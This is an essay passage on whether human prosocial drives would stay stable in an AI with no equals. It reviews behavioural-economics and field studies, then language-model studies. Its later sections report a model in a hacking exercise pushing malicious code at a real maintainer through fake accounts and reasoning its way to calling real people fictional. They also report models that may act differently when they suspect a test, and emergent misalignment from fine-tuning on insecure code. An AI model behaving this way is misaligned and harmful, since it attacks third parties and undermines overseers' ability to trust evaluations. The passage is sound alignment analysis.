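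When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually decline. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to the many people who want to contribute a little less than others do. If one member of a group of four never contributes and the other three each give 90 percent of the previous round's average, an average of 10 tokens falls to 6.75 in the next round and about 1.4 after five rounds, although none of the four has become less kind.

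The mix of types also varies between societies. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon left an average of 22 percent for the group, and 38 percent left nothing. Students in Michigan given the same instructions averaged 43 percent. In a similar game, the Aché of Paraguay averaged 65 percent, and fewer than 2 percent gave nothing.

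Confusion may account for some of the conditional cooperation. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, note that many people also look like conditional cooperators in placebo versions of the game, where nobody should have a reason to cooperate. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West told people that they were playing with computers and that no other person would gain. About half still contributed more when the computers contributed more. So the 61 percent probably includes many people who misunderstood the game. It may also include people with a sincere habit of returning favours who apply it even where it makes no sense.

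Punishment can stop the decline in contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Players punished free riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought no material benefit. Average contributions rose from about 19 to 58 percent of the endowment when groups changed every round, and from about 38 to 85 percent when they stayed together. But when Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 places, contributions rose much less in some of them, including Athens and Muscat, where many players punished people who had contributed more than they had. The threat of punishment also works only on players whom the others can punish.

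### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave 19 people in a dictator game a choice between taking $6 and leaving the other player $1, or taking $5 each. Fourteen of them, or 74 percent, chose the equal split.

A second group of dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The other person's payoffs might be the same as before or reversed, so that taking $6 left the other person $5. The dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent didn't. When the payoffs were the same as before, only 6 of 16 dictators, or 38 percent, chose the equal split.

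These samples are tiny, but a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covers more than 6,500 participants. In it, 40 percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant. Completely indifferent people can't account for that drop, because they wouldn't bother to click but would take the $6 either way. It comes from people who didn't care enough to learn the facts but would have given up money for someone else if they had known them.

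This fits Byrnes's point that Sympathy Reward can also make people look away. The wish to think well of oneself could have the same effect. A dictator who doesn't click can tell herself that the other person probably did fine.

### Favouring one's own group

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, by about 0.32 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider will be more generous than one about an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism.

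People favoured insiders less in dictator games (0.19 standard deviations) than in games where each player's earnings depend on what the others do (0.42). Much of the favouritism therefore seems to come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return. It was mostly extra generosity towards insiders, with little sign of hostility towards outsiders.

In 2017, Angelo Romano and colleagues found favouritism towards compatriots in 17 societies. In 2021, they reported a larger experiment in which 18,411 people in 42 nations cooperated more with people from their own country. This favouritism was similar across the nations studied. It was also similar whether decisions were private or public, so people don't seem to favour compatriots just to impress them.

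These effects are modest, and most people who would help an insider in such a game would probably help an outsider too. But many of these experiments use trivial groups, such as people who prefer one painter to another, and the players have no history of conflict.

### What the laboratory leaves out

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them, so in the 1990s Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged dictator games in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. Giving fell by about half. In contrast, when dictators could see the recipients and learn a little about them, average giving rose to about half the money. Much of what looks like kindness to strangers therefore depends partly on who might know about it and how unfamiliar the recipient is.

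Subtler reminders of being watched have less effect. Nettle et al. (2013) found that images of watching eyes made people more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift. A larger meta-analysis, Northover et al. (2017), found no reliable effect on either measure. Apparently people care about whether someone can find out what they did, and a picture of eyes doesn't make that more likely.

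Experiments on generosity usually involve small sums. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing, Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 that stakes as high as three months' income don't change the results much. But players may make generous offers in that game because they fear a refusal. In dictator games, where the recipient can't refuse, a 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay found that people give a slightly smaller share when the stakes are higher.

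Ryan Dwyer and colleagues gave a much larger sum, $10,000 each, to 200 people in seven countries. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including about $1,700 in donations to charity. Whether they had to tell their Twitter followers about their spending made no clear difference. However, the money was a windfall, and a good deal of it went to family and friends. The recipients also knew that researchers would see how they spent it.

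Experiments probably make people look less generous than they are by relying on students, but may make them look more generous by not giving them real power. A participant in a dictator game controls a few dollars for a few minutes, then goes back to a world in which other people can refuse to deal with her. An experimenter can hide one decision from everybody but can't permanently remove other people's ability to respond to what she does.

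### How many people are only conditionally kind

Dana, Weber and Kuang's figures give rough estimates of the size of three groups, assuming that the chance to stay ignorant made nobody kinder. About 38 percent of people would have split the money equally with or without that chance, and 26 percent would have taken the $6 either way. The remaining 36 percent were kind only when they could not avoid knowing what their choice would do. The figures from Vu and colleagues suggest that this last group is smaller, at about 16 percent.

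Other conditions affect different numbers of people. By the same reasoning, about 60 percent of the dictators in List's experiment gave only when they could not take money from the other player. In public-goods games, at most about 61 percent of players base their contributions on what others give, and the share is lower if many of them are confused about the game. Changing which group the recipient belongs to affects far fewer decisions.

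People differ in how kind they are. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, even months later. But experiments find very few people who are extremely kind. In the dictator game, for example, only 5 percent of dictators give everything. The 36 percent who give nothing may not be selfish in general, since someone who keeps $10 from an unseen stranger may still pick up a peg that somebody has dropped.

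In some settings, therefore, most people are kind only under certain conditions. In the experiments so far, a substantial minority stay kind when one condition changes, but nobody has tested the same people with every condition removed at once. An AI that had taken control would be close to that situation, because no one could punish it, check what it had done or make it look at the results.

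## Kindness outside the laboratory, and under unequal power

Researchers have studied kindness outside the laboratory by handing in lost wallets, testing people who gave a kidney to a stranger, and watching security camera footage of street fights.

### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries for *Civic honesty around the globe*. A research assistant went to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, told an employee that he had found a wallet in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a see-through case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with a local man's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

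Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, reporting rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. Americans asked to guess the results for their own country expected reporting to fall as the sum rose, and leading economists didn't expect an increase either.

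Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Security cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change the effect of money. Employees were also 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is useful only to its owner, so some employees apparently cared about the owner. In a survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and his colleagues conclude that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike can grow faster than the temptation to keep the money as the amount rises.

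The study's main advantage over a dictator game is that the employees didn't know they were in an experiment. But they were at work, where a colleague might have noticed the wallet, and $94 is a modest sum. Cohn told the University of Zurich that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. This can't be true of everyone, since employees failed to report roughly half of the wallets containing $13.45.

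Countries' average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent. China had the lowest rate. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment there in 2023, they found that many employees who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Some of the gap between countries may therefore reflect differences in how people use email.

### Kidneys for strangers

In February 2025 Aly Coyle became the hundredth person in Northern Ireland to give a kidney to a stranger, and saved the life of a six-year-old boy in England. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper about children who decide to become vegetarian, cites estimates of more than 1,000 such donations in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. The American figure averages about 180 a year, or fewer than one person in a million.

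Psychologists cannot ethically ask volunteers to give up an organ for a study, so they study people who have already donated one. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 unusually altruistic ones, including 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as aid workers and people who had risked their lives in rescues. The altruists stood out most for their honesty-humility, a trait that includes an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense.

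Kidney donors, rescuers and aid workers also reported less personal distress in emergencies. If Byrnes is right that distress makes people look away, engineers who want an AI to help might need to limit its distress as well as strengthen its sympathy.

The researchers also asked some participants how much money they would give up for people at different social distances. The answers roughly fit this formula:

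v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the other person's place on a list of the 100 people closest to the participant, V is the amount before any reduction for distance, and k sets how quickly the amount falls. For people who had given a kidney to a stranger, k was about a quarter of the ordinary figure. If V is $80 and an ordinary person's k is 0.05, that person would give up about $13 for number 100 on the list, while someone with a quarter of that k would give up about $36. The donors still gave up more for the people closest to them, but the amount fell much more slowly with distance.

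Designers would also like an AI to care about strangers without sacrificing some people to benefit others. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports something like this in 61 kidney donors. Compared with 58 other adults, the donors more strongly supported helping everyone impartially, but were no more willing to approve of harming people for the greater good.

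These studies tested people after they had donated, and giving away a kidney may change how someone sees herself. Donors can also expect admiration from friends and hospital staff. So the studies show that some people will make a serious sacrifice to help a stranger, but not that they would do it if nobody could know.

### Fights on camera

After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later research has questioned that account, but the story inspired decades of experiments in which people were less likely to help when others were present. These experiments rarely measured how often a victim gets help from anyone. Researchers can't ethically stage a real assault, and the other bystanders are often actors told to do nothing.

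For *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, for example by standing between the two sides, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. This rate did not differ significantly between the three cities.

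The 90.9 percent figure applies to crowds, with an average of 16.3 bystanders present and 3.8 of them, or about 23 percent, stepping in. If each person independently had a 23 percent chance of helping, a crowd of 16 would include at least one helper about 98 percent of the time, but a lone bystander would help only 23 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real people influence one another. But they suggest that a victim can usually count on help even if most bystanders do nothing, whereas people living under a single superintelligence would depend on that one system's decisions.

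Some of the helpers probably knew the people fighting, since the researchers counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025), a review of research using such footage, reports that social ties help predict who steps in and that helpers rarely get hurt.

Helpers can also face someone too powerful to stop. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* examines a case in Minneapolis in 2020, in which a police officer knelt on Floyd's neck and ignored the pleas of people on the pavement. The bystanders could see that Floyd was dying, but the officer was armed, had colleagues with him and could have had them arrested.

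### Kindness without equals

In most of these cases, the people who helped lived among others who could praise them, blame them or retaliate. A superintelligence might have no equals. One reader of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asked Berg whether human prosocial values stay stable only because people live among many others with roughly equal power. Berg replied that he hadn't thought much about it.

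A critic of Turner and Pope illustrated the objection by imagining someone who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that he could end any conflict by destroying his opponents. The critic wouldn't expect this person to care much about others, and a reader who otherwise defended Turner and Pope agreed. The critic suggested that equality matters partly because a healthy person may support help for the sick, knowing she could fall ill herself. The resulting rule that everyone counts equally also protects people who were never strong. An AI that never expected to be weak would have less reason to support such a rule.

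The best-known evidence that power corrupts is weak. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards humiliated students playing prisoners, but records that emerged later show that the organisers had coached the guards. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to recall a time when they had power over someone, then draw the letter E on their own foreheads. A third of them drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of students who recalled being under someone else's power. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people ignore other points of view. A much larger project repeated the experiment at 20 universities and found no such effect.

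Experiments that give people real power over money are more convincing. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues let leaders decide what they and their followers would earn. Leaders could raise their own pay in ways that lowered the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. A single team ran these experiments, so an independent replication would help.

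Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines in New York because their immunity stopped the city from making them pay. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted the unpaid tickets over five years and found about 250 for each Kuwaiti diplomat and none for Norwegians or Swedes. When the city started taking away offenders' diplomatic plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent. Many diplomats therefore obeyed the parking rules only once the city could punish them, while others had obeyed them all along. This evidence is limited, because illegal parking is a minor offence and diplomats with immunity still answer to their superiors.

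Slavery and animal farming are much larger failures of care for the powerless. Slave ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa, and nearly two million of them died crossing the Atlantic. Slaveholders lived alongside the people they enslaved, so they saw the faces and heard the voices that, in Byrnes's model, should trigger human social instincts. Today people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every person on Earth, though many who eat meat would hate to hurt a pig themselves. In both cases, people have benefited from harming victims who could do little to stop them.

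### People who care about the powerless

Parents have almost complete power over a newborn, and most use it to keep the baby fed and safe. In *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, a father writes that his children's wellbeing matters more to him than his own, but acknowledges that countless parents neglect or abuse their children. Parental care shows that kindness does not require equal power. But it is a special case because evolution strongly favoured it, and relatives, neighbours and courts may still step in when it fails.

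Abolition is a better example of care for strangers. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that it cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year for 60 years. Christiano thought humanity would spend a millionth of its resources on helping the weak, and Britain's share was around 20,000 times that. But enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. A large uprising in Jamaica began in December 1831, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

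Turner answers the objection from equal power by proposing to learn from the people who do care about weaker beings. He called the objection an argument by analogy because it goes from the fact that some people don't care about weaker beings to the conclusion that an AGI won't either, without explaining how care arises. A vegan reader added that engineers have to make one artificial mind care, not a whole civilisation, so they could study animal advocates and ignore the average meat-eater. This reader regarded animals as morally equal to children and suspected that concern for animals comes from parental instincts.

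Animal advocates are good evidence that human-like minds can care about the powerless. They are weaker evidence that such a mind would stay kind if it had no equals, because they grew up among other people and still depend on them, and hardly any have held great power. Researchers could learn how the advocates' concern arose without learning whether it would survive a lifetime of absolute control.

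### Fear of being caught, or pride in being honest

Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents it as an argument between his inner pessimist and inner optimist about Approval Reward, the proposed drive that makes people enjoy others' good opinion.

The pessimist starts with Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and imagines the shame. That works because someone might catch him. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

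The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Someone may behave well because of how a cartoon character would see her, and she has no reason to brainwash a character who doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that pride in imagined approval needs occasional contact with real people who can object, and that people start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. Lee is a mixed example, since his government held an opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for more than 22 years.

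The optimist notes that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and that the shame he imagines comes from failing to meet his own standard.

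Byrnes gives no formula, but the disagreement comes down roughly to whether the last term here is large enough. A person tells a lie when:

gain > (chance of being caught × shame) + damage to pride

Suppose someone would feel 100 units of shame if she were caught lying, and she takes no pride in honesty. A lie that gains her 5 units is worth telling once the chance of being caught falls below 5 percent. If she would also lose 20 units of pride by lying, she won't tell that lie even when nobody could find out. But she might tell one that gained her 50, and a superintelligence could have far more to gain from a lie than any human does. The wallet study offers some hope, because keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money. Nobody knows whether that feeling would grow as fast as the temptation if the lie could gain control of the world. The optimist might also object that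 a proudly honest person doesn't weigh each lie this way.

One reader doubted Byrnes's account of his own motives and suspected that people like him choose what to investigate through unconscious calculations about status. Byrnes answered that genes can't specify a goal as abstract as status, or make people deceive themselves so precisely. Even if he is right, he was introspecting as someone who has always lived among equals.

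Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and depends on how they form. He is wary of teaching an AGI honesty through the approval of a person it admires, because that approval would sometimes reward only the appearance of honesty, which is easier to learn. He prefers to begin with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. An AGI with these feelings might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same.

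He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but he can't yet explain every step. The riskiest step is from wanting to know the truth to wanting to tell it. Almost any capable system would want accurate beliefs, because they help it achieve its goals, and a skilled liar needs them too.

### Norms and institutions

Perhaps people treat each other well mainly because of the societies they live in. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that self-interested people behave well because they decide together which behaviour is acceptable, through anything from gossip to courts, and adjust their conduct to match, rather than because they all have the same inborn preferences. The talk recommends building AI agents that can recognise and follow these norms, training models to justify their behaviour in debate, and having human juries oversee what they do.

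*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) concludes that appropriateness is a more useful idea than alignment for thinking about how to govern AI. It warns that trying to align an AI may impose one group's values on others. It also points out that people follow some norms without being able to state them.

The field evidence partly supports both explanations. The rate at which people reported lost wallets varied widely between countries, and inherited differences presumably don't explain why Norwegian diplomats followed parking rules more than Kuwaiti diplomats did. But adding money to the wallets raised reporting almost everywhere, and bystanders stepped in at similar rates in three very different cities. Inborn motives may explain why people everywhere respond to others' needs, while norms affect how far they go. Norwegian and Swedish diplomats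 also followed the parking rules when the city couldn't punish them, so people can carry norms into places where nobody enforces them.

If this is right, a perfect copy of one human brain could learn norms, but which norms it learned would depend on the people around it. Engineers would have to give it something like a childhood among others, and might also have to keep the adult system in a society that could hold it to account.

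The institutional explanation doesn't solve the problem of unequal power, and may make it worse. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that institutions work by redirecting self-interest. A property right, for example, makes theft less rewarding than trade without making people less greedy. The paper proposes arranging competition between the parts of an AI system so that aligned behaviour benefits each of them most. But theft is less rewarding than trade only while someone can punish the thief, and a superintelligence with no equals could take what it wanted. Human institutions would restrain it only if it had come to value their rules for their own sake, which again depends on its motives.

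Developers could instead build many AI systems that keep one another in check. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven principles for institutions among AI agents, and warns that arrangements that improve a group's performance don't ensure that it pursues good ends. American courts and police, for example, helped maintain slavery by returning escaped people to their owners and fining or jailing those who had helped them escape.

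## Whether language models are a second example

Turner and Pope wrote in 2022 that people had observed exactly one process that produces agents who care about each other. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models now do a good deal of skilled work, and most of them talk like considerate people. If they are generally intelligent and care about others, humans are no longer the only example. But if the models copied their kindness from humans, researchers might learn little from them about how kindness arises.

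In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then reward the model for answers that people rate highly and, increasingly, for completing tasks.

### Freelance projects and steaming mugs

The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 41.3 percent for that model, released in November 2026, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's tests, the new model could work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days and direct hundreds of other agents. Also in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.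 *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The best models still get some very easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 of them, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Nearly three quarters of the models' remaining mistakes involved reading an image.

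These mistakes are fairly weak evidence against general intelligence, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A test of questions that people tend to get wrong would make humans look unreliable too. Fable 5.2's failure to match a professional's work on more than half of the freelance projects is stronger evidence. Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company without help is much harder, though few people could pass it either. The best models are now general enough that anyone who still calls humans the only example has to argue mainly that the models don't care about others.

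### Games with nothing to lose

In the dictator game, people give away about 28 percent of the money on average. A small Llama model gave away 46.4 percent in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares many such studies, reports that models are mostly fairer or more cooperative than people. Models have done worse in at least one game where players need to coordinate.

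The models behind these averages differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who play once cooperate about 37 percent of the time.

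Ten-round games can help show which models cooperate only while it benefits them. With a partner who cooperates in every round, a player earns 30 points by always cooperating and 32 by defecting only in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso couldn't rule out that it just fails to reason this way about the last round.

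Cooperation also changed greatly from one generation of models to the next. Among OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the old scores aren't enough to predict the new ones.

Longer reasoning can make a model less generous. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public-goods game in which four players decide whether to pay into a fund. The fund doubles the money and splits it equally, so each contributor gets back only half of what she puts in. The researchers ran the game 100 times with each model:

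| Model family | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned about 3,900 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned about 740. Claude barely changed when it thought longer, so longer thinking doesn't inevitably make models more selfish, though a general trend like that would be worrying. Some of the drop may come from how a model interprets the question. In one run, GPT-4o listed its own reasoning steps, the last of which was to ensure its self-interest, apparently because it treated the game as an exercise in strategy.

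A more basic weakness of all these results is that a model has no use for the money or points it gives away, whereas a student who gives away $5 can't spend it on lunch. The model's training data probably also included descriptions of the dictator game and of what a decent person is supposed to do. These experiments are good evidence of which choice a model would label as right, but they can't show whether it would give up something of value to it.

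### What a model says and what it does

Researchers can ask a model to describe its values, ask it to choose between options in an imaginary situation, or give it tools and watch what it does. The first two methods show only what the model says, and a model that has read millions of descriptions of good behaviour could do well on both without being disposed to behave well.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared the first two in 24 models. On a questionnaire, the models rated themselves 77.5 percent altruistic on average. When they had to choose between a selfish and a generous option, such as relaxing on Saturday or helping a neighbour move, they chose the generous one 65.6 percent of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself 89 percent altruistic and choosing the generous option 56 percent of the time.

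The 12-point average gap means less than it seems to. The 77.5 percent is an average rating of 5.65 on a 1-to-7 scale, converted to a percentage, while the 65.6 percent is a share of choices. A model with accurate self-knowledge would not necessarily get the same number on both. A better test is whether the models that rate themselves highest also choose most generously. The correlation was 0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 24 models. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models were told to imagine advising a friend, so they were recommending generosity to someone else.

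Agents with their own work to do provide a better test. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave AI agents separate tasks in a shared workspace. The agents often made changes for one another without being told to, even though they gained nothing and the rules required a reviewer to handle such requests. When the researchers left an agent fewer turns for its own task, it helped less and eventually stopped. This resembles how a kind person behaves when busy, but it could also be a habit of answering requests whenever there is time.

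### Attacking someone it said was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

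AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Someone who attacks a character in a game needn't be cruel, so the investigators wanted to know whether the model had honestly mistaken real people for characters.

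Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue in a simulation where it could do no damage.

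With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run. After the investigators added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued attacks they had described as harmful, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI character because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encouraged it, though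 their evidence is indirect. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its review of similar incidents.

A mistaken belief that the target wasn't real can't explain attacks that continued when the model could say, if asked, that the target was a real person. But the question may have prompted it to consider the harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included any reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 may have had the kind of context-dependent value that shard theory describes, a concern for strangers that influenced its answers in conversation but had little effect during a difficult task.

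Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six did so in 8 percent or less, and two of them, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. These figures are hard to interpret because some models suspected that the exercises weren't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently when it believes a situation is real. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs, so the newer models may be better behaved or just better at noticing a test.

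### Careless code and cruel answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. They called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow task had changed the model's behavior much more broadly.

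The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have been responding to what the request and the code together implied about the assistant. A programmer who secretly leaves holes in a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model seems to have learned to behave like such a person. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity associated with villains and other immoral characters in ordinary text. They could produce the effect by strengthening this pattern and suppress it by weakening the pattern. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also reversed the effect.

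People can change for the worse too, but no kind adult is known to have started recommending the enslavement of humanity after a few hours of writing bad code. These models' kindness seems much easier to remove than most people's, and also much easier to restore.

### Three accounts of the models' kindness

Language models have no parents or childhood and did not evolve in small groups. If they care about people and count as an independent second case, then kindness doesn't require any of those things, which data about humans alone can't show.

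Language models seem unlikely to be independent of humans, because they learned from human writing, which includes many examples of people comforting, thanking and forgiving one another. A plaster cast of a hand shows that plaster can hold the shape of a hand, but not how hands grow. If the correlation between the two cases were 0.9, for example, together they would give as much information as 2 / 1.9, or about 1.05, independent cases. Language models would therefore add little evidence to arguments like Christiano's, which estimate how often kindness arises.

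On this second account, the models' kindness comes from the human writing they were trained on. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* says there is evidence that further training leads a model to adopt a coherent character, and that pre-training text influences which one. It suggests that an AI trained purely to follow instructions might take on the character of a sociopath, because few other characters in human writing lack concern for others. Forethought isn't sure how seriously to take this possibility, but emergent misalignment looks like a similar phenomenon.

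According to a third account, the kindness is superficial and developers add it after pre-training. Companies all pre-train on large amounts of human text, but their models cooperate at very different rates, which supports this account. Companies also decide how much their models should care. According to Forethought, OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to treat benefit to society as a goal of their own, whereas Anthropic's allow Claude to give it some weight. When Zhang and colleagues told their Llama model that it was selfish, it gave away 22.1 percent of the money instead of 46.4 percent.

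However, the same study suggests that the generosity is more than a way of talking. The researchers identified the 2,048 patterns of internal activity, about one in 4,000 of those they could measure, that differed most between the model's generous and selfish play. Changing these patterns changed how much the model gave, and an adjustment derived from the dictator game also worked in several other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money in another player. It invested 43.2 percent when the researchers shifted the patterns toward generosity and 2.8 percent when they shifted them toward selfishness.

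These patterns may have more to do with fairness as a rule than with sympathy. Those linked to strategy, such as the ones that promote the words "equal" or "zero", strongly affected giving, while those linked to emotional words such as "sad" had little effect. The model was small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may work differently.

The borrowed account explains most of this evidence. Human text supplies the characters, and later training selects among them, which is why companies get such different results and why a few thousand training examples can change so much. If so, humans remain the original source of the kindness. Language models still have an advantage over brains as research subjects, because no neuroscientist can turn a person's generosity up or down and repeat the experiment under identical conditions. But studying a language model may only show how it stores kindness that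 it copied, which wouldn't explain how kindness arises where there is nobody to copy.

### Whether borrowed kindness would last

In the second of two 2025 essays called "Foom & Doom", Byrnes accepts that language models mostly don't scheme against people, but he expects more powerful AI to be different. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what a person would write, and its predictions then become its own behaviour. It can copy kind behaviour without any drive to be kind.
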